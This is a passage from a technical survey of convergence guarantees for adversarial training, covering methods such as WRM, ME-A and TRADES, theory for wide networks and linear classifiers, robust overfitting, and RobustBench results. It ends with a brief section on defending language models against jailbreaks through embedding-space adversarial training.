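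*A Barrier-Metric First-Order Method for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2026) removes the kinks with a barrier, a term that grows without limit towards the edge of the allowed set. The inner solution then stays strictly inside the set and varies smoothly with the outer variables. The argument requires a strongly convex inner problem, which corresponds to a strongly concave attack. The original inner maximisation does not meet this condition, but Fast-BAT's inner problem does because of its quadratic term, so a barrier could give Fast-BAT a smooth objective if the network is smooth.

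Even a smooth version of Fast-BAT would still have the linearisation's errors. On $w\delta-\frac13\delta^3$ with $z=0$ and $\lambda=1$, Fast-BAT's objective is minimised at $w=0$, where WRM and FGSM training also end up.

Robey and colleagues (2023) separate the two objectives for a different reason. They argue that an attacker should aim for misclassification, which the largest cross-entropy loss does not guarantee. Suppose one perturbation gives the right class a probability of 40% and two wrong classes 30% each, while another gives the right class 45% and one wrong class 55%. The losses are 0.92 and 0.80, so an attack that maximizes cross-entropy picks the first, but only the second causes a misclassification. Their attack, BETA, targets each wrong class in turn and keeps the perturbation that puts a wrong class furthest ahead of the right one.

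BETA has no convergence theorem for training. Danskin's theorem does not apply, because a perturbation that maximises the attacker's objective need not maximise the training loss. The gradient of the training loss can therefore include a nonzero term for how the perturbation changes with the weights, even when the attack is exact. BETA's weight update omits this term.

### Smoothing the outer problem

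Moreau Envelope-A (ME-A) leaves the inner maximisation alone and changes the outer problem. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, add a second set of weights $u$ as an anchor and solve

$$\min_u\ \min_w\ \Big\{\Phi(w)+\frac p2\|w-u\|^2\Big\}.$$

For fixed $u$, the minimum over $w$ is the Moreau envelope of the robust loss with parameter $1/p$. It has the same global minimisers as the robust loss, so on $w\delta-\frac13\delta^3$ the solution is still $w=1$. The algorithm runs several steps of ordinary adversarial training with the extra pull towards $u$, then moves $u$ part of the way towards the new weights. Smoothed GDA uses a similar pull.

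Xiao and colleagues designed ME-A to counter robust overfitting, the fall in robust test accuracy late in training. For weakly convex losses, they bound the gap between training and test performance by a term of order $T^q/n$, where $T$ is the number of anchor updates and $q<1$. This bound requires accurate solutions to the inner problem. The corresponding bound for ordinary adversarial training has an extra term of order $T^q\epsilon$, which more data doesn't reduce. Their optimisation theorem covers only convex losses, so they do not prove that ME-A reaches a stationary point when it trains a neural network.

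Their lemmas come close to such a proof, however. If the loss is $L$-smooth in the weights and $p=2L$, the envelope is smooth with constant $2L$, and its gradient at $u$ is $2L$ times the difference between $u$ and the exact inner solution. Moving the anchor is therefore gradient descent on the envelope with an inexact gradient. Suppose the inner loop ends within a distance $s$ of the exact solution and the anchor moves all the way to the new weights. The earlier inequality for inexact gradients then gives

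$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\|\nabla\Phi_\lambda(u_k)\|^2\ \le\ \frac{4L\Delta}{K}+4L^2s^2,\qquad \lambda=\frac1{2L}.$$

With exact attacks and bounded gradients, $N$ inner steps reduce the expected $s^2$ at a rate of $1/N$. Reaching tolerance $\tau$ then takes on the order of $\tau^{-4}$ weight updates in total, as in Jin and colleagues' theorem on nearly perfect attacks. If the attacks only come within $a$ of the maximum, the bound on $s^2$ levels off at $a/L$, which leaves a floor of $4La$, the same as in their theorem. The anchor therefore does not remove the need for accurate attacks.

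The bound on the training-test gap also needs anchor steps that shrink like $1/t$. With these steps, the same argument guarantees only that the smallest squared gradient falls like $1/\ln K$, so the two guarantees need different step sizes.

The extra pull made little difference in the experiments. Xiao and colleagues varied $p$ from 0 to 100,000 on CIFAR-10, and robust accuracy stayed between 62.40% and 63.86%. At $p=0$, where it reached 63.17%, the method is stochastic weight averaging, an established technique that averages the weights over training.

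### Was Kim and Seo's count right?

Kim and Seo's 2022 count leaves out WRM, whose theorem appeared in 2017, before the papers on Dynamic AT and YOPO. Mangoubi and Vishnoi's equilibrium was also available by 2021, and Fast-BAT appeared that December. Fiez and colleagues published their conference paper in 2022. BETA, ME-A and the work of Khanduri and colleagues came later.

Whether WRM belongs in the count depends on how the problem is defined. Kim and Seo measure stationarity for the original loss, with perturbations confined to the ball. The theorems for WRM, Fast-BAT and smooth attacks concern other objectives, and a greedy adversarial equilibrium is a different kind of solution, so none of these results contradicts the count under that definition. If a guarantee for a method's own training objective is enough, WRM alone raises the count to three.

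Even under the strict definition, the case for leaving out WRM's 2017 proof is weak. The proof's key lemma applies to any smooth, strongly concave loss, whether the concavity comes from a penalty or is assumed. Kim and Seo accept strong concavity inside the ball as an assumption for Dynamic AT and YOPO. Under the same assumption, WRM's proof works without a penalty. It then covers training against PGD or any other attack, provided the attack comes close enough to the maximum.

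## For which models is a low robust loss guaranteed?

Theorems guarantee a low robust loss for two kinds of model: linear classifiers whose training data stay linearly separable under every allowed perturbation, and very wide networks whose weights hardly move during training. For wide networks, the attack must also find a perturbation close to the worst one. With a weaker attack, the theorems bound only the loss against that attack. Even for a linear classifier, the guarantee depends on how training updates the weights, because refitting the classifier completely after each attack can cycle forever.

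### Why very wide networks are easier

*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proved the first of these results for networks. The proof relies on the network being very wide and starting from random weights. The output is then the sum of small contributions from a huge number of units, so training can change it a lot while moving each unit's weights very little. For nearly every input, the same ReLU units stay active throughout training, and the output is almost linear in the weights. If the loss is convex in the output, the training problem is almost convex in the weights for any fixed perturbations.

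Convexity allows a short proof that makes no demands on the attack. Let $f_k(w)$ be the average loss at the perturbations that the attack found in step $k$, and let $g_k$ be its gradient at $w_k$. Compare the weights with any fixed alternative $u$. A step of size $\alpha$ gives

$$\|w_{k+1}-u\|^2=\|w_k-u\|^2-2\alpha\langle g_k,\,w_k-u\rangle+\alpha^2\|g_k\|^2,$$

and convexity gives $f_k(w_k)-f_k(u)\le\langle g_k,w_k-u\rangle$. No attack can do more damage at $u$ than the worst perturbation, so $f_k(u)\le\Phi(u)$. Suppose $u$ lies within $D$ of the starting weights and the gradients have norm at most $G$. Adding up $K$ steps with $\alpha=D/(G\sqrt K)$ yields

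$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}f_k(w_k)\ \le\ \Phi(u)+\frac{DG}{\sqrt K}.$$

The proof treats the attack as an opponent who may choose a new convex loss at every step, a setting known as online learning. It doesn't require the loss to be concave in the perturbation or the attack to vary smoothly with the weights. For a real network, the bound includes an extra error term because the output is only almost linear, and this term shrinks as the width grows.

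Gao and colleagues apply this idea to ReLU networks of any depth, training all but the first and last layers. After each step, their algorithm pulls the weights back to within a fixed distance of their initial values. People do not use this correction in practice. Gao and colleagues conjecture that it is unnecessary, and they prove the result without it for two-layer networks with a smooth activation.

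*Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) also drops this projection, for two-layer ReLU networks with only the hidden layer trained. The approximation by a linear model has to hold at every input the attacker might choose, not just at the training images. Zhang and colleagues show that for a network of width $m$, the chance that the approximation fails at any one input is at most about $\exp(-m^{1/3})$. This bound is small enough to cover a fine grid of inputs without requiring a width exponential in the number of pixels.

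### Loss against the attack and robust loss

The left side of the bound is the loss against the attack used in training, while the right side contains the true robust loss of $u$. If the "attack" leaves every image unchanged, the theorem still applies, but it guarantees a low loss only on unaltered images, which ordinary training achieves without any robustness. The theorem also does not rule out catastrophic overfitting when the attack is FGSM, because the loss at the FGSM points stays low when this happens.

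If the attacks come within $a$ of the maximum loss on average, the average robust loss exceeds the bound by at most $a$. For wide networks, the attack's accuracy therefore matters as much as in Jin and colleagues' theorem, and is just as hard to certify.

Other work analyzes the attack itself. Deng, He and colleagues (2020) proved in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* that, for a two-layer network with quadratic loss, projected gradient ascent finds a local maximum in polynomially many steps with high probability. A local maximum can lie far below the global one, so this result does not supply the missing condition.

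### How wide is wide enough?

For the bound to be useful, some $u$ near the starting weights must have a low robust loss. Gao and colleagues split the problem in two. To come within $\tau$ of the best robust loss available within a region of size $R$, a network with $H$ layers needs a width of order

$$\max\left\{\frac{R^9H^{16}}{\tau^7},\ d^2\right\},$$

where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. Ignoring constants, five layers with $R=1$ and $\tau=0.1$ would need about $1.5\times10^{18}$ units per layer. Extra depth only makes the bound worse, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

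They then have to show that the region contains a robust network. For two-layer networks with squared ReLU units, their proof uses a width of order $\tau^{-(d+1)}$, up to a logarithm and a constant that depends on the data. For MNIST images, which have $d=784$ pixels, and $\tau=0.1$, $\tau^{-(d+1)}$ is $10^{785}$.

Zhang and colleagues remove the exponential dependence on $d$ by assuming that the training images are well separated. They scale each image to length 1 and let the attack move it within a Euclidean ball of radius $\epsilon$. If all pairs of images are at least $r$ apart, with $r>2\epsilon$, a width polynomial in $d$ and $(n/\tau)^{1/s}$ is enough to bring the loss against the attack down to $\tau$, where $s=r(r-2\epsilon)$. The number of training steps is $1/\tau^2$ times another polynomial in $(n/\tau)^{1/s}$.

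Their proof builds a robust classifier directly:

$$f^*(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,q\big(\langle x_i,x\rangle\big).$$

The polynomial $q$ is close to 1 when $x$ is near training image $x_i$ and close to 0 when $x$ is near any other training image. Every perturbed image therefore receives nearly the right label. The closer together the training images are, the more steeply $q$ has to fall, and the wider the network must be to reproduce it.

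"Polynomial" can be misleading here because $s$ appears in the exponent. With 50,000 images, $\tau=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, $r$ would be about 1.22 and $(n/\tau)^{1/s}$ about 14,000 if the images were spread out like random points in the input space of Zhang and colleagues. If the closest pair were 0.3 apart, $(n/\tau)^{1/s}$ would be about $10^{95}$. Zhang and colleagues report that very few CIFAR-10 images have a very close neighbour. Those few could be left out of training, but the model might then misclassify them.

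Some extra capacity is unavoidable. Gao and colleagues prove that a family of classifiers that can robustly fit any labels on any $n$ sufficiently separated points must have a VC dimension of order $nd$. (The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way.) Without the robustness requirement, a network with a VC dimension of order $n\log n$ is enough. The VC dimension of a fixed-depth network is roughly proportional to its number of weights, so robustly fitting CIFAR-10 would take about 154 million weights in the worst case, ignoring constants and logarithms.

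Experiments on networks far smaller than those in the theorems support the general point about width. In *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Li and Li (2025) trained 34-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD. Accuracy on perturbed training images rose from 64.19% for the narrowest network to 79.82% at twice the width, 97.37% at five times and 99.57% at ten times.

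But the theorems probably do not explain this success. In the regime they cover, a network behaves like a linear model on top of random features that training hardly changes. In ordinary networks, adversarial training does change the features, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion's edge-detecting filter showed.

### Linear classifiers on separable data

For a linear classifier, the attack has an exact formula and the robust loss is convex in the weights, so the analysis does not need a linear approximation. If the perturbations lie in a Euclidean ball of radius $\epsilon$ and the labels are $y=\pm1$, the attack adds $\epsilon\|w\|$ to the exponent $-y\langle w,x\rangle$ in the logistic loss.

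The margin of a classifier is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest training example, provided that it classifies them all correctly. Let $\gamma$ be the largest margin that any linear classifier achieves. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, assume that $\epsilon<\gamma$, so that some classifier withstands every perturbation, and that no example is longer than 1. Starting from zero weights with a first step of size 1, followed by steps of a small enough constant size $\alpha$, full-gradient adversarial training satisfies

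$$\Phi(w_t)\ \le\ \frac1t+\frac1{\alpha(t-1)}\left(\frac14+\frac{\ln^2t}{(\gamma-\epsilon)^2}\right).$$

This bound applies to the robust loss at the current weights, and the bound tends to zero. The general theory of convex functions with kinks would give only a rate of $1/\sqrt t$, but here the only kink is at $w=0$, and the proof shows that the weights stay away from it after the first step. When each step uses one random example, Charles and colleagues prove that a similar rate holds with high probability for the average of the weights.

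The bound on the loss also implies a margin. If the average robust loss over $n$ examples is at most $\ln2/n$, no example has a robust loss above $\ln2$, so no allowed perturbation changes a classification and the margin is at least $\epsilon$. For $\gamma=1$, $\epsilon=0.5$, 100 examples and the largest step size the theorem allows (about 0.24), the bound guarantees this margin after roughly 410,000 steps.

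Ordinary training can take far longer than adversarial training to reach the same margin. Charles and colleagues consider a single example, $x=(1,0)$ with label 1, and start from the weights $(0,c)$. Ordinary gradient descent never changes the second weight, and the first grows only like $\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. With $c=10$ and a step size of 1, reaching a margin of 0.9 takes about 930 million steps. (The lower bound printed in the paper, $e^{c/(1-\epsilon)}$, is too high and would give $e^{100}$.) Adversarial training with $\epsilon=0.9$ and the same step size reaches that margin in 13 steps, because the term $\epsilon\|w\|$ shrinks the useless second weight.

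Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, prove a matching rate of $\ln^2t/t$ for the exponential loss and also analyze the direction of the weights. When perturbations are limited to a Euclidean ball, this direction converges to that of the classifier with the largest margin. Ordinary training converges to the same direction, but only at a rate of $1/\ln T$ over $T$ steps. Adversarial training achieves a rate of $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, if $\epsilon$ is set below $\gamma$ by a gap that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$.

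The rate is faster because the weights grow faster. The part of the weight vector that points away from the best direction stays bounded, so its share of the total falls as the vector grows. When $\epsilon$ is just below $\gamma$, the attack keeps the loss high and the weights keep growing quickly. But choosing $\epsilon$ this way requires knowing the largest margin in advance, and the purpose of the training is to find the classifier with that margin.

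For pixel-wise perturbations, the robust loss still falls at a rate of $\ln^2t/t$, but the proved convergence rate for the classifier's direction is only $1/\ln t$. The direction converges to that of the classifier with the largest Euclidean margin on the perturbed data. If $\epsilon$ is larger than $\gamma$, no linear classifier is correct under every perturbation, so the robust loss cannot approach zero.

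### A two-layer network that learns features

Li and Li prove convergence for a two-layer convolutional network that learns features from the data, but with a much weaker attacker. Each artificial image consists of several patches, one containing a signal that reveals the label and the others containing random noise. The attacker can change only the strength of the signal, but can almost erase it. The training objective is a weighted average of the losses on the original and perturbed images.

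After a warm-up period, the norm of the gradient is at least a constant times the loss. Each step of size $\alpha$ then lowers the loss $\mathcal L$ by at least a multiple of its square:

$$\mathcal L_{t+1}\le\mathcal L_t-b\,\alpha\,\mathcal L_t^2\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad\frac1{\mathcal L_{t+1}}\ge\frac1{\mathcal L_t}+b\,\alpha .$$

The loss falls at least as fast as $1/t$, up to logarithmic factors. It goes to zero, its lowest possible value, even though the problem is not convex.

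The network achieves this by first learning part of the signal and then memorising the noise patches of each training image, which the attacker cannot alter. On new images, the signal is enough for correct answers unless an attacker weakens it, and the memorised noise does not help. The theorem therefore shows that the training loss approaches zero while the error rate on new images under attack is at least about one half. In a simulation with 20 training images, accuracy under PGD was 100% on the training images and 17.5% on new ones, while accuracy on unaltered new images was 98.5%.

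The restriction on the attacker is necessary even for the training images. Under the theorem's assumptions, the noise is much weaker than the signal, and the perturbation budget is almost as large as the signal. An attacker that could use that budget anywhere could reverse and amplify the noise patches, which would fool the network on the images it has memorised.

### Refitting after every attack

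Gradient training moves the weights only slightly between attacks. The guarantee can fail if training instead solves the outer problem completely each time. Charles and colleagues study a method that, after each attack, picks any linear classifier that separates all the original and perturbed examples seen so far. Even with two original examples, an unlucky sequence of choices can keep the margin below a fixed target for a number of rounds exponential in the dimension.

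Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, analyse a version of adversarial training that trains only against the latest attack. In each round, the attacker finds the worst perturbation for the current linear classifier, and the trainer then finds the best classifier for those perturbed examples. Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if its average size is no larger than $\epsilon$, since the attacker can then cancel or reverse its average relation to the label.

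A small example shows what goes wrong. Let every training example have the features $(4y,\,y)$, and let the attacker change each feature by up to 2. The first feature is robust and the second is not. The trainer minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights,

$$\max\big(0,\,1-y\langle w,x+\delta\rangle\big)+\|w\|^2 .$$

If the perturbed features are $y\,u$, the best weights are $u/\|u\|^2$ for every $u$ that occurs below. Starting from two positive weights, the rounds go as follows:

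| Round | Perturbed features, times $y$ | Refitted weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (2, −1) | (0.40, −0.20) |
| 2 | (2, 3) | (0.15, 0.23) |
| 3 | (2, −1) | (0.40, −0.20) |
| 4 | (2, 3) | (0.15, 0.23) |

The attacker reverses the second feature, the trainer learns the reversed relation, and the attacker reverses it again. Balcan and colleagues prove that this happens to every non-robust feature, so its weight is never positive twice in a row or negative twice in a row. If there are enough non-robust features and the penalty is large enough, the weights do not converge.

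The example has a better solution at $w=(0.5,0)$, with perturbed features $(2,0)$. This pair is a Nash equilibrium, since neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. The robust objective is 0.25 there, but 1 at both points of the cycle, which is no better than with all weights at zero. In the general model, Balcan and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists and that its weights are unique and are zero on every non-robust feature.

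Alternating best responses can even leave the equilibrium. When the second weight is zero, changing the second feature has no effect on the loss, so all changes to it are equally good for the attacker. Only shifting the feature to exactly zero gives the trainer no reason to use it again. The attack formula in the paper does not change the feature in this case, so the trainer trains on $(2,1)$ and moves the weights to $(0.4,0.2)$, and the cycle restarts.

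This is consistent with the convergence theorems, which cover algorithms that take one gradient step per attack instead of refitting. In the example, the robust objective is convex and the gradient at a worst perturbation is a subgradient of it, so gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps converges to $(0.5,0)$. The theorems also bound the loss of the weights without requiring the attacker's last perturbation to form an equilibrium with them.

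An experiment by Balcan and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 and varied the number of gradient steps between attacks. With one step, accuracy under attack was similar to that of direct descent on the robust loss. It was about 10 percentage points lower with two steps than with one, and almost 20 points lower with three.

Alternating training can produce a model with no robustness. On artificial data with 2,000 weak, non-robust features and one feature that matched the label 70% of the time, it reached 100% accuracy on unaltered examples and 0% under attack. Direct descent on the robust loss reached 70% on both.

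*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) describes a similar process in deep networks and attributes robust overfitting to non-robust features that the network memorises after the step size is cut. No convergence theorem supports this account, and the paper notes that existing equilibrium analyses cover only toy models.

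## Do methods with guarantees train more robust networks?

Experiments so far show no sign that methods with guarantees train more robust networks. In Kim and Seo's comparison, Dynamic AT did much worse than PGD training, which they do not count among the methods guaranteed to reach a stationary point. A minibatch algorithm did best, but their theorems do not cover it. The most robust networks on public benchmarks were trained with PGD attacks, and most of their lead comes from extra training data, larger networks and longer training.

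### Kim and Seo's comparison

Kim and Seo trained a four-layer network on MNIST for 50 epochs with $\epsilon=0.4$, an eight-layer residual network on SVHN for 15 epochs with $\epsilon=4/255$, and an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with $\epsilon=8/255$. They ran each method five times. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent, and its spread between runs, under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. The last column gives accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

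| Training | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, unaltered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten-step PGD | 44.30 ± 4.60 | 66.40 ± 0.83 | 45.84 ± 0.46 | 76.19 |
| Dynamic AT | 10.00 ± 3.87 | 61.04 ± 0.52 | 34.18 ± 0.18 | 67.93 |
| YOPO | 14.63 ± 10.09 | 44.71 ± 2.24 | – | 83.99 |
| MSI-HG | 44.51 ± 2.04 | 67.86 ± 0.15 | 48.27 ± 0.20 | 82.04 |

YOPO did not converge under the learning-rate schedule that the other methods used on SVHN and CIFAR-10, so Kim and Seo used the YOPO paper's settings for SVHN and copied its published result for CIFAR-10. That result was 44.72% under a 20-step attack with a step size of 2/255. MSI-HG reached 48.91% under Kim and Seo's own 20-step attack, which had a step size of 1/255.

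MSI-HG's lead over PGD training on MNIST depends on the attack used for testing. MSI-HG led by eight points under 20-step PGD (62.34% against 54.24%) but by only 0.2 points under the stronger attack in the table. Most of the eight-point lead therefore came from images on which the shorter 20-step attack failed to find a perturbation that fooled the network.

On CIFAR-10, MSI-HG still led under the stronger attack, but the PGD baseline was weak. Wong, Rice and Kolter had reached 50.69% with seven-step PGD training, using the same kind of network and the same $\epsilon$ and test attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had reached 50.04% with ten steps. Both results are above MSI-HG's 48.27%. Kim and Seo also tuned MSI-HG's box size and number of attack steps for each dataset, but mostly used recommended settings for the other methods.

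Kim and Seo report that MSI-HG was more accurate after 15 epochs on CIFAR-10 than PGD training was after 30, with similar computation per update. This is the main evidence for their conjecture that the minibatch version converges faster than $O(1/\sqrt K)$. But the learning curves show test accuracy, while the theorem for the full-gradient version bounds the joint measure on the training images. A method can gain accuracy quickly while its gradients shrink slowly, or the reverse.

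### Why the results for Dynamic AT disagree

In their own paper, Wang and colleagues found Dynamic AT two to three points better than PGD training on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step attack, but Kim and Seo found it almost 12 points worse.

Wang and colleagues trained for 120 epochs, while Kim and Seo trained for 30. Both teams lowered the FOSC threshold from 0.5 to zero over roughly the first 80% of the run, which left 20 epochs with the threshold at zero for Wang and colleagues and six for Kim and Seo. Wang and colleagues also started with a learning rate of 0.01 and reduced it in two steps, whereas Kim and Seo raised theirs to a peak of 0.2.

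The starting threshold may also have been wrong for the new networks. FOSC scales with $\epsilon$ and with the network's input gradients, so 0.5 can be hard to reach for one network and trivial for another. Wang and colleagues suggest estimating the threshold from the average FOSC of weak attacks such as FGSM. Kim and Seo kept 0.5 throughout, even on MNIST, where they raised $\epsilon$ from 0.3 to 0.4. If one PGD step brings FOSC below the threshold, Dynamic AT is single-step training for much of the run.

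Weak attacks do not fully explain the result, though. Training with them usually makes a network more accurate on unaltered images, but Kim and Seo's Dynamic AT network was eight points less accurate on those than their PGD network. Poor accuracy on both altered and unaltered images looks more like a badly tuned or unfinished run than a fault of the method, so I would put little weight on the 34.18%.

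RobustBench, a public leaderboard, allows a fairer comparison for YOPO because it tests every network with the same attack, AutoAttack. Three entries use the same wide 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 without extra data. Their accuracy under attack is 44.83% for YOPO, 44.04% for the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, and 41.47% for Free AT. Different teams trained these networks, so the 0.8-point gap between YOPO and PGD training is weak evidence that YOPO is more robust. Neither Dynamic AT nor MSI-HG has an entry.

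### Robust overfitting

Even an algorithm that minimises the robust loss perfectly might not produce the most robust network. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that long PGD training keeps lowering the robust loss on the training images while accuracy under attack on test images falls. They call this robust overfitting. It differs from catastrophic overfitting, where robustness collapses on the training images as well.

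The table converts their error rates into accuracies under attack. "Best" is the highest test accuracy at any point in training, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | $\epsilon$ | Best | Final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the best network appeared shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100. Smoother schedules did not prevent the later decline, and their best results were lower. Wider networks were more robust both at their best and at the end of training, but the gap between their best and final robustness remained.

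Stopping early recovers most of the loss. With 1,000 training images held out to choose the stopping point, an 18-layer network reached 53.1% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the 53.3% at its best epoch. Other remedies did less well when training ran to the end:

- Blanking out a patch of each image gave 51.2%.
- Mixing pairs of images gave 50.9%.
- Penalties on large weights gave 47.0% at most.

Early stopping combined with 500,000 extra images, labelled by another classifier, did better than early stopping alone and reached 59.8%.

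This makes small differences between training algorithms hard to interpret. TRADES, a method with a modified loss, had a reported accuracy of 56.6% under a 20-step attack, which people took as a substantial improvement on PGD training. Rice and colleagues got 57.7% from early-stopped PGD training with the same attack and network. When they ran TRADES to the end of training, its accuracy fell to 49.4%. They did not test Dynamic AT, but the advantage reported in its paper is much smaller than the eight points that early stopping adds on CIFAR-10.

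Robust overfitting probably had little effect on Kim and Seo's CIFAR-10 results, because their runs were short. PGD training and MSI-HG both ended within half a point of their best accuracy. On MNIST, however, Dynamic AT and YOPO each finished about 12 points below its best accuracy under 20-step PGD.

### What the leading networks use

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on unaltered images. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024). They train against ten-step PGD with a random start and steps of 2/255, much like the attack Mądry and colleagues used in 2017. They also use the TRADES loss, momentum, weight decay, slightly softened labels, a running average of the weights, and 300 million synthetic images from a generative model.

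TRADES trains on the unaltered images and penalises any change in the predictions. If $p_w(x)$ is the vector of class probabilities for image $x$, the loss on that image is

$$\ell(x,y,w)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_w(x)\,\|\,p_w(x+\delta)\big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Bartoldson and colleagues set $\beta=5$.

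The Dynamic AT and YOPO theorems assume strong concavity, which is impossible for this loss whatever the network or $\epsilon$. Strong concavity would require the divergence at $\delta=0$ to be greater than the average of its values at $\delta$ and $-\delta$, but the divergence is zero at $\delta=0$ and never negative.

Jin and colleagues' theorem on nearly perfect attacks fits the recipe better. Bartoldson and colleagues use SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, so the objection about ReLU's kinks doesn't apply. However, the attack would still have to come very close to the maximum, which nobody can certify for a network of this size. The theorem also covers only plain gradient steps without momentum.

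Other leading entries use nearly the same recipe. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes ten-step PGD, the TRADES loss and synthetic images as the state of the art. The table combines the paper's CIFAR-10 figures with the top RobustBench entry. A wide residual network labelled "28-10" has 28 layers and is ten times the standard width.

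| Network | Synthetic images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wide residual 34-10 | None | 55.27% |
| Wide residual 28-10 | 1 million | 63.35% |
| Wide residual 28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% |
| Wide residual 70-16 | 50 million | 70.69% |
| Vision transformer | 50 million | 71.31% |
| Wide residual 94-16 | 300 million | 73.71% |

The network trained with one million synthetic images scores eight points higher, even though it is slightly smaller. Increasing the number to 20 million adds another four points, but training also lasts six times as long, so the gain can't be attributed to the extra data alone.

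Model size matters less than the table suggests. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights using as much computation as the 70-16 network, which has 267 million. The smaller network was trained on more data and reached 71.59%, almost a percentage point higher.

Regularisation helps most when data is scarce. Huang and colleagues add a term that aligns the classifier's internal features with those of an image-generating model. The term raised accuracy by 2.4 points without synthetic images, 0.7 points with one million and 0.6 points with 20 million.

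Training details can matter as much as data. The 34-10 network in the first row is the same size as the one that scores 44.04% with Mądry and colleagues' method, and neither was trained on synthetic images. Their scores differ by 11 points, far more than the difference between YOPO and PGD training on that network.

The leaderboard also shows how much measured accuracy depends on the attack. One entry adds an operation to the top network and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first. An attack adapted to that operation lowered its accuracy to 73.10%, and it now ranks second.

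All these networks are more robust than ordinary networks but less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 98 CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design where figures were available. The robust models were 7.6 points less accurate on average.

More computation alone is unlikely to close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate from their training runs that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Some perturbed images no longer show their original class. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 perturbed test images that fooled the top network, and the team judged 727 of them invalid for this reason. Keeping the original label on such images would be wrong by human judgement, so zero robust loss at $\epsilon=8/255$ is not quite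 the right goal.

### How close to stationary are trained networks?

If guarantees mattered in practice, networks closer to a stationary point might be more robust. There is little evidence on this, and most of it concerns the attack rather than the weights.

Wang and colleagues varied the step size of 20-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 and measured FOSC in the last epoch. Steps of $\epsilon/2$ or $\epsilon/4$ gave the most robust networks, and the FOSC values of these networks were more concentrated near zero than those of the others. The loss distributions were almost the same for all step sizes. Varying the number of steps from 10 to 40 hardly changed FOSC or robustness.

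Late in training, FOSC was most concentrated near zero for Dynamic AT, followed by the curriculum method and then PGD training. The methods ranked in the same order for robustness to 20-step PGD. This correlation comes from only a handful of networks, and it does not hold throughout training, since FOSC was lowest early on.

These values are too high for the Dynamic AT theorem to guarantee much. Wang and colleagues' figure of under 30% for PGD training covers FOSC values from 0 to 0.1. If it is a share of the images, more than 70% of attacks ended with a FOSC above 0.1, so the average was above 0.07. With the earlier illustrative constants for that theorem, the error floor would be above 1.4, compared with 0.13 for the part of the bound that shrinks with training.

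For the weights, the closest measurements are the noisy batch gradients that Liu and colleagues computed at the perturbations PGD found, rather than at the true worst-case perturbations.

Another experiment suggests that accurate attacks matter more for some images than for others. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) picked out training images whose classification changes under a perturbation less than a tenth of the usual size. Reducing the perturbations of these images to a tenth of the usual size, or to nothing, had almost no effect on the network's final robustness, but weakening the attacks on the other images seriously reduced it. The convergence bounds average the attack's error over all images, so they don't distinguish between the two groups.

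### Language models

Adversarial training of language models mostly aims to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful answers it would normally refuse. Text is made of discrete tokens, so an attacker cannot change a prompt by a tiny amount, as they could a pixel. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that searching over tokens often takes too much computation to be practical during training.

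Two methods from 2024, CAT and CAPO, attack the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. Like PGD, the attack follows the gradient, here with respect to the embeddings, and keeps the perturbation small. A later method, MixAT, adds some attacks on the tokens themselves and has a similar running time.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes itself as the first theoretical analysis of this approach. It bounds how badly jailbreak prompts can affect linear transformers, a simplified kind of language model, after training on perturbed embeddings. The bound falls as the training perturbations grow, which helps explain why perturbing embeddings protects against attacks on tokens. The paper does not address convergence, so it does not show that training a full-sized language model reaches a stationary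 point.

The general theorem on nearly perfect attacks could apply here if the model is smooth, but, as with images, it requires a level of attack accuracy that can't be verified. Its guarantee would also be for the loss under perturbed embeddings. Most points near a token's embedding don't correspond to any token, so even an exact stationary point of that loss may not be a stationary point of the loss under real jailbreak prompts.
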